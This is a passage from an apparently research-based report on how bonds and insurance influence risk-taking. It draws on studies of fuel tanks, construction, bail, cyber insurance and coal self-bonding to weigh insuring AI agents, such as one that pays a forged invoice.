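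Competition gives insurers another incentive to reduce losses. Suppose a $1,000 sprinkler system prevents an average of $3,000 in fire losses over the life of a policy. If the insurer cuts the premium by $2,000 on the condition that the customer installs sprinklers, both are $1,000 better off. An insurer can offer this discount and let each owner decide, whereas a government would typically require sprinklers in every building of a certain type, including those where they cost more than they save.

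Ben-Shahar and Logue accept that insurers' interests sometimes differ from society's. In American states with no-fault car insurance, for example, drivers' own insurers pay for most of their injuries, so those insurers have little reason to discourage a heavy vehicle that protects its driver but endangers everyone else. An insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay, not those above the policy limit or excluded from coverage.

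The argument also depends on what insurers know. Economists usually assume that policyholders know more than insurers about how careful the policyholders are. Ben-Shahar and Logue reply that a homeowner knows whether the house has sprinklers, but an insurer with thousands of claims has a better idea of how much sprinklers help. Their reply is convincing for house fires, because insurers can compare many similar buildings and last year's fires are a good guide to next year's. Insurers can also learn from experiments, such as the hurricane simulations at a research centre the industry pays for. The reply is less convincing for a new product with few past claims, especially one that can change whenever a model provider releases an update.

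A discount for a precaution may only restore care that the policyholder would have taken without insurance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore asks whether insurance reduces harm overall after accounting for moral hazard, and treats the answer as depending on conditions such as whether the policyholder is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it could owe. An insurer that can observe such a firm's precautions has more room to improve them.

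### What each needs to know about a contractor

| | Surety | Liability insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | Can this contractor finish this job? | How often do contractors like this one cause harm, and how much does it cost? |
| Money | Could the company and its owners repay a claim? | Can the company pay the premium and deductible? |
| Amount of work | All current jobs and pending bids, with or without bonds | Sales, payroll or another measure of how much activity could cause harm |
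| Conduct | Honesty, competence and management | Which precautions it takes, and how much each reduces losses |
| Other firms' losses | Helpful | Essential for setting a price |
| After issue | Progress, costs and profit on each job | Claims, and changes that make past claims a poor guide |

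## Do bonds and insurance make contractors safer?

Sureties turn away contractors they distrust, so bonded contractors would probably have better records than unbonded ones even if bonds did not change how anyone worked. Comparing the two groups is therefore of little use for judging whether bonds make contractors safer. The most informative studies look at a change in the law that gave coverage to a whole group of contractors, took it away or changed its price, and compare that group with similar contractors the change did not affect.

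### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

One of the best of these studies is about gas stations. Steel fuel tanks rust underground, and the leaking fuel can reach drinking water. In the late 1980s the US government began requiring tank owners to prove they could pay for a leak, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to provide this cover. Such funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and raised the rest of their money from a fuel tax. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 Michigan's tank owners had to buy private insurance.

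*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the switch. Owners had cover throughout, so the study tests the effect of pricing cover by risk, not the effect of having cover. Private insurers based premiums on a tank's age, material and construction, and on the site's history of leaks. In 2004, one large insurer's prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The paper also reports that in 1997 one insurer refused to cover a typical three-tank system from 1975, with bare steel tanks and no rust protection, while two others charged $3,800 and $5,610.

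| Leaks per 100 sites per year | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.5 | 2.6 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.2 | 2.8 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.6 | 1.8 | 49% |

Most of Michigan's improvement would probably have happened anyway. Federal rules required leak detection on existing tanks by the end of 1993 and rust protection by the end of 1998. Better tanks had come onto the market, and more than half of all sites closed in each state. Illinois and Indiana show roughly what those changes achieved without private insurance.

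To isolate the effect of insurance, Yin and colleagues subtract the fall in Illinois's leak rate from the fall in Michigan's. The difference is 1.5 leaks per 100 sites per year, or 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million less in cleanup costs. This method tends to overstate the effect of insurance, because Michigan started with more leaks and had further to fall. If Michigan's rate had dropped by the same 46% as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. Insurance would then explain only the remaining drop of 0.9, or about 2,000 leaks over the eight years, which is still a large effect for a change in how owners paid for insurance.

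The premiums gave owners a reason to act before a tank leaked. If a station in Michigan had three single-walled tanks, all 25 years old, replacing them a year early would save about $3,300 in premiums. Paying for the new tanks a year sooner would cost the owner about $2,700 under the study's assumptions. An owner in Illinois faced the same cost but saved nothing on premiums. At stations that stayed open throughout the period, the number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois.

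These long-running stations accounted for about half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois. The rest came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan did not close more of its stations than Illinois did, but the ones it closed had leaked more often. Insurers may have pushed out the worst sites by charging them more or refusing to cover them.

One insurer raised the premium by only 10–20% after a leak, which for a 25-year-old tank meant less than $300 a year, while the average cleanup cost $125,000. Insurers therefore seem to have influenced owners mainly by basing premiums on visible features of the tank.

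The study's main weakness is that only one state changed its policy. The reported margins of error allow for mistakes in the leak records, but not for the possibility that something else in Michigan affected the results around 1995. Owners might also have started hiding leaks to keep their premiums down. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because an unreported leak could bring a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before purchasing a site. They recommend repeating the comparison in the nine other states that had closed their funds to new claims by 2007.

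### Builders and oil producers

The main evidence on performance bonds comes from a change in US federal purchasing rules. On October 1, 2010, the government raised the contract value above which a builder needs a bond. On the same day, it exempted more contracts, in both construction and other services, from many of its own checks, such as cost certifications and production surveillance. *Can the Private Sector Ensure the Public Interest?* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2018) separates the two effects by comparing construction with the other services. Contractors in other services lost only the government's checks, while builders also lost the bond, so the difference between the two groups should show the bond's effect.

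By this method, removing the bond worsened performance by 9% on time and 4.2% on cost. Removing the government's checks improved performance by 7.2% on time and 5.3% on cost, apparently because the checks had caused delays, especially in less competent offices. *Supplier selection and contract enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022), a later version of the research, estimates that bonds reduce delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After premiums, the government saves about 4% of its construction budget.

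Builders experienced both changes at once, and in the 2018 paper the effects nearly cancelled out. Construction contracts did 1.8% worse on time and 0.6% better on cost. The estimated effect of the bond therefore depends on the assumption that the government's checks burden builders as much as they burden other contractors. If the checks burden builders less, the bond achieves less than estimated. Delays and overruns are also only a rough guide to safety, since a builder can finish on time and on budget and still do dangerous work.

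Fewer than 1% of federal construction contractors default, and some critics conclude from this that bonds are a waste of money. Giuffrida and Rovigatti reply that the rate may be low because sureties keep weak builders out. A builder that a surety considers risky pays a higher premium, which raises its bid and makes it less likely to win the job. Giuffrida and Rovigatti's data on individual firms support this explanation, although the 2022 article calls its evidence on how sureties select and monitor builders "suggestive".

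A bond requirement in the Texas oil and gas industry had a clearer effect on which firms did the work. Small producers could use bankruptcy to escape liability for environmental damage they could not afford to clean up, an example of the judgment-proof problem. From 2001, a Texas law required producers to buy cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, the price depended on a producer's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record.

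Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small producers reduced their output and that their environmental performance improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that it may have been doing more harm than good. These results match what the theory predicts once firms must bear their own losses.

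As in Michigan, much of the evidence comes from a single change in one state. Anything else that hurt small producers more than large ones at the time, such as a fall in prices, could look like an effect of the law. The requirement may also have driven out some small firms that were careful but short of cash. An industry's record improves when careless firms shrink or leave, so a better record doesn't prove that each surviving firm became more careful. Either change would help a client choosing an invoice agent, but a requirement that works by pushing firms out could also exclude a good agent whose operator cannot get a bond.

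### Bail and the people who enforce it

Studies of bail help separate the effect of having money at stake from the effect of having a third party watch. American courts often release defendants before trial on condition that they forfeit a sum of money if they fail to appear. A defendant who cannot raise the money can pay a commercial bond dealer to guarantee it. This resembles a surety bond, with the defendant as the builder and the court as the client. Dealers often ask relatives to co-sign, as a surety asks a builder's owners to do.

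Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, studied felony defendants in about 40 large American jurisdictions between 1988 and 1996. They matched defendants who had used a bond dealer with defendants released in other ways, by alleged crime, criminal record, age and other recorded traits. Defendants with a dealer were 28% less likely to miss a court date than those released on a simple promise to return. Among defendants who did miss a date, those with a dealer were 53% less likely to still be at large a year later.

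Defendants with a bail bond dealer missed court about as often as those who had paid their bail in cash, but once they had missed a date, they were 64% less likely to remain at large for a year. The dealer's advantage over a cash deposit was therefore in finding people who had run away. A dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to return a defendant before losing the money, and has collected addresses, employers' names and details of the family car in advance. The police have many other duties, and Baltimore alone had 54,000 unserved arrest warrants in 1999.

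Matching can account only for traits that appear in the records. If dealers or judges noticed something else about a defendant, such as a supportive family, the dealers' apparent success may come from having more reliable clients. Helland and Tabarrok checked for this by comparing how often each group was arrested for a new crime. They reasoned that dealers should have little influence on new crimes, because a new arrest doesn't usually cost a dealer the bond. Rearrest rates were similar for defendants with a dealer and those released on a promise, which suggests that the groups were alike. If their reasoning is correct, a bond's effect is also limited, because dealers work hard to prevent the one failure that costs them money and have little reason to prevent others.

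A later study casts doubt on whether the money matters much by itself. In February 2018, Philadelphia's new district attorney told prosecutors to stop requesting cash bail for 25 kinds of lesser offence. *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (Ouss and Stevenson, 2022) compared these cases with others in the city, using 22,589 cases from the months before and after the change. The share of eligible defendants released without financial or supervisory conditions rose by 11 percentage points. About as many defendants stayed in jail as before, so the reform mainly changed the conditions of release.

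Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable increase in missed court dates or new charges after the reform. For offences where the reform reduced cash bail but not supervision, they could rule out an increase of more than one or two percentage points. Missing court is already a crime, so bail may add little to the existing threat. Some defendants also miss court because they forget or cannot organise their lives, and no amount of money at stake is likely to help someone who forgets the date. In an experiment that Ouss and Stevenson cite, text-message reminders reduced missed dates by 21%.

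The Philadelphia study has the stronger design because it relies on a sudden change in policy. But most of the affected defendants would otherwise have paid a deposit of $500 or less, or accepted supervision or a debt payable only if they missed court. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a serious felony defendant could lose a parent's house. Commercial dealers were also uncommon in Philadelphia, so it provides little evidence about the effects of their reminders and pursuit.

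The two studies are compatible if much of a bond's value comes from the third party's work to protect its money. If so, the invoice firm would be better served by a surety that reads the agent's payment logs every month than by one that only holds a deposit. Reminders and automatic checks would also be useful where failures are honest mistakes, which a larger penalty does little to prevent.

### When insurance makes people less careful

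The main evidence that insurance can increase harm comes from car insurance. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault rules, which limit a driver's liability for injuring others. It concluded that insurance led to more road deaths, through moral hazard. It estimated that no-fault rules increased deaths by about 6%, although a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10%.

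The summary suggests this could happen because insured drivers go a little faster, wear seat belts less often or keep an old car without airbags. They may also drive more, which would cause more deaths even if they drove just as carefully on each trip. A related study, *On the Road Again*, found that road death rates from 1982 to 2006 were higher when states required drivers to carry more insurance.

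States choose their own laws, and a state that changes its insurance rules may also be changing its speed limits or policing, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The gap between 6% and 10% is another reason not to rely on either figure. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because drivers risk their own lives as well as other people's money and so have a strong reason to be careful even when insured. If insurance makes even drivers less careful, it could have a larger effect at a software firm, whose staff face no physical danger from a bad payment.

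Private insurance seemed to help in Michigan and hurt on the roads partly because tank owners and drivers started with different cover. Michigan's owners already had nearly free cover from the state, so private insurance gave them a new reason to be careful. Compulsory car insurance gave cover to people who had previously faced the cost of a crash themselves. Insurers could also check the age of a fuel tank, but in those years they had no practical way to know whether a driver was speeding or wearing a seat belt.

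### Learning from pooled claims

Insurers can also make people safer by sharing what they know. Their claims files describe thousands of accidents in detail, including many kinds that a single hospital or manufacturer would see too rarely to notice a pattern.

In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on malpractice claims that had ended. They found that breathing problems were a major cause of death and brain damage, and judged that better monitoring could have prevented many of these cases. Two suitable devices were coming into use. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows whether a breathing tube is in the windpipe. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986 and added requirements for both devices over the next few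 years.

Anaesthesia then became much safer, but the project's own researchers were cautious about the cause. *Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney and colleagues, 2006) found that deaths and permanent brain damage made up a shrinking share of claims from 1975 to 2000, but that this decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. Breathing problems did become a less common cause of the worst injuries after the monitors arrived. Claims files also leave out patients who never made a claim, so they can't be used to measure how often anaesthesia goes wrong. They are more useful for finding possible problems than for proving that a remedy worked.

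The insurers' role was to provide access to their files. Doctors identified the pattern and wrote the standards, and manufacturers supplied the devices, which they would have sold anyway. The project may have led hospitals to adopt the devices sooner, but nobody can observe how quickly they would have bought them without it.

American car insurers went further and paid for their own research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crashes new cars and publishes ratings from good to poor. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, pools insurers' claims by make and model, which can reveal when a precaution works only in tests. Antilock brakes performed well on test tracks, for example, but in the 1990s the data institute found no reduction in crash claims for cars that had them.

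Cars were becoming safer for many reasons, including federal standards and government crash tests, so the institute cannot take credit for the overall fall in deaths. Its influence is easier to see in a test it introduced in 2012, which simulates a car's front corner hitting a tree or pole. Federal rules required no such test. Only three of the first eleven models earned one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers then redesigned many cars to do better. The insurers changed these cars mostly through publicity, by giving buyers a rating that manufacturers wanted to advertise.

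### The case against relying on insurers

The law professors Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often lack the incentive or the data to regulate the people they cover. Their argument is a reason to be cautious about Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim that insurers can sometimes regulate better than governments.

Each insurer would prefer to wait for another to pay for safety research. Suppose one spends $1 million to learn which tests best predict whether an invoice agent will pay a forged bill. As soon as it offers a discount for passing those tests, its rivals can offer the same discount without having paid for the research. Car insurers avoid this problem by sharing the cost of their institute, but such cooperation is much harder to organise in a small, new market.

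An insurer can also make money when losses are high, as long as it predicts them well enough to charge more than it pays out. If every invoice agent became twice as safe, competition would eventually lower premiums too, and insurers might end up with a smaller business. A strict insurer can lose customers to one that asks fewer questions, particularly when policies last only a year and precautions take longer to reduce losses.

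Insurers have the least data on rare or unfamiliar losses. An insurer with only a few claims to study may charge every customer a high price or give them all a low coverage limit, and neither gives a customer a reason to become safer.

The field studies support part of this criticism. Michigan's insurers did not invent the double-walled tank, and federal regulators already required leak detection. But the insurers were still useful because they put a price on precautions that engineers already understood, which the state funds had failed to do. The sceptics' argument is stronger when nobody yet knows which precautions work than when effective precautions are known but customers lack a reason to take them.

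### What the successful cases have in common

Coverage worked best when the third party could observe the important precautions or a good substitute for them. A tank's age and construction are easy to verify, but a driver's habits are not. A payment cap on an invoice agent would also be easy to verify.

Large numbers of similar risks also helped. The records for Michigan, Illinois and Indiana covered about 236,000 tanks, most of which faced the same danger from rust. With that many similar tanks, an insurer can tell which features cause losses and which only look risky. Large numbers are not enough on their own, though, since car insurers had far more customers and still could not prevent moral hazard.

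The third party also has to find out about failures soon enough to respond. Rust takes years to eat through a tank, but leak detectors and routine inspections usually let owners and insurers find the problem before it poisoned a well. A bail bond dealer knows on the day of the hearing that a client has not appeared. A stolen invoice payment should also be discovered fairly quickly, because the real supplier will ask for the money, but a series of small overpayments might go unnoticed for years.

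Finally, the price or the terms have to change with the contractor's conduct. Michigan's private insurers charged ten times as much to cover some tanks as others, while sureties rely more on refusing to bond builders or limiting their jobs. State tank funds could in principle refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that the funds did not necessarily do so, because owners and legislators saw payment as an entitlement and refusing it would have delayed the cleanup.

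## Where have bonding and insurance markets failed?

The tank funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money after charging owners the same low fee whatever the condition of their tanks. Private bonds and insurance have also failed, sometimes because nobody had set aside enough money to pay, and sometimes because the guarantor had plenty of money but misjudged or ignored the risk.

### Bonds without enough money behind them

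Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to provide financial security in case they don't. A company can buy a surety bond or pledge collateral. States may also accept a self-bond, the company's own promise to pay, if the company meets requirements such as a minimum net worth. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, coal was the only mining or energy industry GAO had reviewed in which federal rules allowed self-bonds. A self-bond costs a company almost nothing, but the state needs the money mainly when the company can't pay.

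The three largest American coal companies, Peabody, Arch and Alpha, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016. *Now is the time to end self bonding*, a report by WORC, which campaigns against the practice, puts their self-bonds at $2.3 billion.

Wyoming had approved about $700 million of Peabody's self-bonds in March 2015. Peabody began applying to renew them on March 31, 2016, and filed for bankruptcy 13 days later. *Investigative Report of Coal Self-Bonding in Wyoming* (2018), from the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, examined whether Peabody had lied about its finances and cleared both the company and the state. The guarantor was a Peabody subsidiary that owned the assets of the coal business, and its audited accounts passed the tests. Peabody had also disclosed a "going concern" notice, a warning that a business may not survive. But a Wyoming official said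 state law required the agency to decide based on year-end accounts and did not let it consider interim accounts or outside reports. A surety with its own money at risk would have been very unlikely to ignore such a warning.

Once a self-bonded company is in trouble, a state can demand a surety bond instead, but sureties avoid companies that are close to bankruptcy. Wyoming and other states negotiated for surety bonds to replace Peabody's self-bonds after the company emerged from bankruptcy, so the $700 million was at risk but taxpayers did not lose it. Macey and Salovaara calculate that four large coal companies shed almost $5.2 billion of liabilities between 2012 and 2017, but that figure includes benefits owed to retired miners as well as environmental costs. In May 2016 the head of the federal mining regulator recommended that states accept no new self-bonds, according to Insurance Journal's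 *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016). GAO later advised Congress to consider abolishing self-bonding.

Freight brokers had bonds, but they were too small. A broker collects money from a company with goods to ship and pays a trucker to carry them. If the broker goes bankrupt before paying, the truckers can claim on its bond. For decades the required bond was $10,000. If a failed broker owed 100 truckers $3,000 each, that bond would have covered about 3% of the debt.

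Congress raised the amount to $75,000 in a 2012 law that took effect in October 2013. The same truckers would now get 25 cents on the dollar. A group of small brokers sued to stop the increase, arguing that it would force many of them out of business, but they lost. The new amount is the same whether a broker arranges ten loads a month or ten thousand, so it will fall behind again as prices rise and brokers grow.

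An AI agent's payments could outgrow a fixed bond even faster than a broker's could, especially if only the operator's own promise backed the bond. But the agent's software records every payment, so a surety could adjust the bond each month.

### Bonds that test the wrong thing

A mortgage broker helps a borrower find a home loan and earns a fee when the loan goes through. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many American states required brokers to post a surety bond or show a minimum net worth. Kleiner and Todd (2007), in *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter*, compared the states' rules with what happened to brokers and borrowers.

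States with stricter financial requirements for mortgage brokers had fewer brokers and fewer subprime loans (loans to people with weak credit). But they also had higher foreclosure rates, and a larger share of their mortgages carried high interest rates. Kleiner and Todd suggest the requirements may have harmed consumers by keeping brokers out of the market.

One possible reason is that a surety wants to know whether the broker could repay a claim but has little reason to ask whether the broker's customers can afford their loans. A borrower who signs a legal but overpriced mortgage usually has no claim on the bond, so the broker can sell such loans for years without costing the surety anything. The remaining brokers can also charge more because they have fewer competitors.

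The study cannot show that bonds caused foreclosures. States may have tightened their rules because their mortgage markets were already in trouble, and states differ in many ways that affect both foreclosures and regulation. Kleiner and Todd do not claim a full causal interpretation. Their results are still evidence against the assumption that a bond requirement is harmless at worst. In the Texas oil industry, where a similar requirement seems to have worked, the cover paid for the environmental damage the state wanted to prevent.

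A surety that studied only an operator's accounts would make the same mistake with an AI agent. But the bakery could prove that a payment went to the wrong account far more easily than a borrower can prove that a loan was unsuitable.

### Guarantors that expected almost no losses

Ambac and MBIA guaranteed a different kind of bond, the tradable loans that towns and companies sell to investors. If a town missed a payment, the guarantor made it instead. Ambac started this business in 1971. American towns rarely default, and those that do usually pay most of what they owe eventually, so the guarantors aimed for zero losses.

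That record seemed to justify holding very little capital. Suppose a guarantor with $1 billion in capital guarantees $100 billion of town bonds and loses 0.02% of that sum in a typical year. Its premiums easily cover the $20 million loss, and its capital could cover 50 such years at once. This looks extremely safe as long as the towns' defaults are mostly independent. If a common cause raises losses to 2% across all the towns in the same year, the guarantor owes $2 billion and is insolvent.

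From the late 1990s, the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA increasingly guaranteed securities backed by home loans, including securities assembled from pieces of other mortgage securities. The securities had top credit ratings and a short history of low losses. But the borrowers all depended on house prices, and when prices fell nationwide, loans that had seemed unrelated defaulted at the same time.

The bond insurer Ambac lost more than $3 billion in the last quarter of 2007. In June 2008 the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's took away the top ratings of Ambac and another bond insurer, MBIA. Investors had paid for the insurers' guarantees largely to get those ratings, so the downgrades also hurt towns that had never missed a payment. In March 2010 Wisconsin's insurance regulator took control of Ambac's worst policies, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy that November.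 MBIA moved its municipal business into a separate company in 2009 and survived.

Correlation was one cause, and the guarantors' choice to rely on what lenders told them was another. MBIA accused lenders of misrepresenting the quality of their loans, and in 2013 Bank of America agreed to pay it about $1.7 billion to settle such claims. But the guarantors had too little capital to cover the losses if they were wrong about thousands of loans at once.

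Agents built on one model could fail together, much as the mortgages behind the securities that Ambac and MBIA guaranteed did. But Ambac and MBIA had to honour guarantees that lasted for decades, while an insurer that sells one-year policies can raise its prices or leave the market.

### Insurers that pay without supervising

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders for acts such as hiding bad news. Baker and Griffith interviewed underwriters, brokers, claims managers and lawyers for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010), the main study of how these insurers behave.

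The underwriters tried to judge whom they were insuring. They studied accounts, met executives and considered less tangible matters, such as whether a chief executive seemed arrogant or staff had incentives to exaggerate results. They charged more when they disliked what they found, but even a high premium was a minor expense for a large public company.

After selling a policy, the insurers did almost nothing to prevent losses. They also had little control once a lawsuit was filed. Executives generally chose their own lawyers and sent the insurer the bills. The insurer could refuse to approve a settlement, but it then risked a larger judgment and a dispute with its customer. Most cases settled, usually for an amount the policies would cover, and the executives rarely paid anything.

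Baker and Griffith proposed that companies publish their premiums, coverage and settlement details. Investors could then treat a high premium as a warning, and executives would have a reason to care about it. Interviews are good evidence of what insurers do, but they cannot measure how much misconduct the insurance causes. Executives also fear dismissal, bad publicity and prosecution, and a policy cannot remove any of these.

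Managers of an AI company may also treat insurance as a routine expense that investors pay for. But they would probably object less to an insurer checking an agent's payment logs than executives do when an insurer questions their decisions.

### Insurers that cannot keep up with the risk

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and computer failures. Insurers have sold it for more than twenty years. According to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), insurers have done little in that time to reduce their customers' exposure to attacks.

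Cyber insurers began with very little data. State laws required companies to report thefts of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret, and many did to protect their reputations. Most early policies therefore covered only data breaches. Insurers later built up their own claims records, but these were of little help in predicting new claims because attackers kept changing their methods.

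Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires. An insurer might ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, a login that requires more than a password. A company that protects its email this way but not its payment system could truthfully answer yes. Insurers learned so little from the answers that they set most premiums by revenue and industry. Companies that spent more on security therefore often saved little on insurance. Insurers would learn more from a technical inspection, but brokers and customers dislike intrusive checks.

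Cyber insurers did not learn as much as they could from their own claims. After an attack on a company, they typically supply a lawyer to oversee the investigation. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the records could help someone suing the company. Insurers therefore sometimes paid for investigations without learning what had gone wrong, whereas the anaesthetists who studied malpractice claims could find this in the files.

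The weaknesses became expensive with the spread of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to release them. The largest American cyber insurers spent 66.9% of their premiums on claims and legal defence in 2020, up from 44.6% in 2019, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021) by the NAIC, the association of America's state insurance regulators. For policies that covered only cyber losses, the ratio was 68% in 2021, and AIG's was 131.8%, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch published by Carrier Management (2023).

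Insurers responded by raising prices and reducing cover. In 2021 they collected 75% more in premiums from 7% fewer policies, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), so the average policy cost almost 90% more. For some industries, insurers cut limits from $10 million to $5 million. They also began to require multi-factor authentication and similar controls. Trout and colleagues argue that doing so earlier might have lessened the ransomware surge. By 2022 the loss ratio on standalone cyber policies had fallen to 43%.

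Trout defends the insurers' record. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread around the world and cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the American cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. Trout attributes the later surge in losses to the pandemic, which almost nobody had foreseen and which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic, but that year's modest loss ratio gives Trout's explanation some support.

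Cyber insurance has been profitable, but this does not show that it makes customers safer, since an insurer can also make money by doubling its prices after a bad year. Fitch found that the average loss ratio for cyber insurance from 2015 to 2022 was seven points lower than that of workers' compensation, the next most profitable line, though it varied nearly three times as much from year to year. Trout concedes that accurate pricing for the whole market is weak evidence that insurers charge each customer the right price, and that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes helped keep the business profitable. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach at an insured company.

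In 2020, loss ratios among the 20 largest insurers ranged from 24.6% to 114.1%, which suggests that skill matters. If the best insurers were better at choosing customers or improving those customers' security, their loss ratios should have stayed among the lowest. The NAIC's figures for 2020 and 2024 allow a rough check.

| Share of cyber premiums spent on claims and legal defence | 2020 | 2024 |
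|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 25% | 12% |
| Beazley | 48% | 9% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 26% | 86% |
| Liberty Mutual | 30% | 71% |
| Zurich | 40% | 78% |
| AIG | 101% | 49% |
| CNA | 106% | 75% |
| Sompo | 114% | 58% |

Hartford and Beazley had low loss ratios in both years, and CNA had high ones. But Berkshire Hathaway, Liberty Mutual and Zurich went from some of the lowest ratios to some of the highest. Two years are too few to separate skill from luck, and a few large claims can sharply raise a small insurer's ratio for the year. A low ratio may also come from high prices or narrow cover. The figures show that an insurer can keep cyber losses well below the market average, but not that it does so by making its customers safer.

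Competition may now be making insurers less likely to apply the lessons of 2020, since an insurer that cuts prices to keep its customers is in a poor position to demand better security from them. Another rating agency, AM Best, puts the American loss ratio for 2025 at 53%, the first above 50% since the ransomware surge, yet prices in early 2026 fell for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). An AM Best analyst told Reinsurance News that insurers raised prices immediately after the earlier surge, but this time are cutting them faster as losses rise.

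Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be as bad or worse for AI. They think insurers could price the risk of self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count. But they consider other risks harder, such as agents placing unwanted orders or transferring money incorrectly, as the bakery's agent did. Companies seldom have to report such mistakes, and experts agree on few specific safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will mainly help AI companies limit their legal liability, perhaps by requiring safeguards that look good in court. They want governments to require incident reports first, and note that a US reporting rule for cyberattacks could have started twenty years earlier if officials had not left the job to insurers.

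Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about data sharing. A record of how often an agent makes mistakes usually contains no personal information and is of little use to attackers, so companies should find it easier to share than details of a hack. This argument is only partly convincing, because the invoice firm would still not want its clients or competitors to see its error rate. Their stronger argument is that data about AI goes out of date within months, so an insurer gains less by keeping it secret from rivals.

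An invoice agent's weaknesses, like those of a company's computer network, can change before the policy is due for renewal, and a questionnaire may miss them. But an insurer can test a copy of the agent on thousands of forged invoices without disrupting the operator's business.

### Old policies under new law

General liability policies in the 1960s and 1970s usually covered harm that happened during the policy year, even if the victim sued decades later. Insurers based their prices on the law of the time, which courts and legislators later changed.

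Asbestos was the most expensive example. Workers who breathed in its fibres often fell ill 20 or more years later, and by then the manufacturer had bought policies from several insurers. In *Keene v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a federal appeals court held that every policy in force between a worker's first exposure and the time the disease appeared could apply. The Superfund law of 1980 made companies pay to clean up waste they had dumped many years earlier, even if the dumping had been legal. Insurers thought their policies excluded most pollution that wasn't "sudden and accidental". But in *Jackson Township v. Hartford* (1982), a New Jersey court held that such a policy covered a town whose landfill had slowly contaminated the local water supply, because the town had not expected or intended the damage.

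Between 1984 and 1986, American businesses' spending on general liability insurance roughly tripled. Some towns, day-care centres and midwives could not find cover at any price. In 1986 the insurance industry introduced a new standard policy that excluded almost all liability for pollution, and offered a version that covered only claims made during the policy year. These changes protected insurers from unexpected claims on old policies by leaving more of the risk with policyholders and the people they harmed.

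Economists and lawyers still disagree about how much of the crisis the courts caused. Priest (1987), in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law*, blamed the expansion of liability, arguing that it led to adverse selection, which drove lower-risk businesses out of the market and pushed prices up further. Others put more weight on insurers' finances. Insurers had sold cheap policies in the early 1980s because high interest rates let them earn a good return on premiums before paying claims. When rates fell and claims grew, they were short of capital and all cut back at once. This account explains the timing better, since the shortage eased in the late 1980s even though courts had not reversed most of their decisions. Changes in the law still help explain why insurers were reluctant to cover pollution afterwards.

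Courts may likewise have to decide whether policies written before AI agents existed cover an agent's mistakes. But a stolen payment is usually discovered within months, so insurers can change their policy wording before decades of claims build up.

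## What cover can the operator of an AI agent buy today?

At the end of 2026, an operator's policy may pay for an AI agent's mistake even if it was written before such agents existed, because it doesn't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Operators can also buy newer policies that name AI losses and charge for covering them, which is known as affirmative cover. Snape (2026), in *Does AI need its own insurance market?*, reports that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common but that much of the risk is still spread across older kinds of policy.

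### What older policies might pay

Suppose the invoice firm already has general liability, professional liability, cyber and directors' insurance when the bakery demands its $60,000.

General liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms, such as defamation in an advertisement. The theft injured nobody and damaged nothing physical, so this policy would probably pay nothing even without an AI exclusion. The policy would matter more if an agent ordered the bakery's ingredients. A substitute flour containing nuts could make a customer ill, who would then have a claim for bodily injury.

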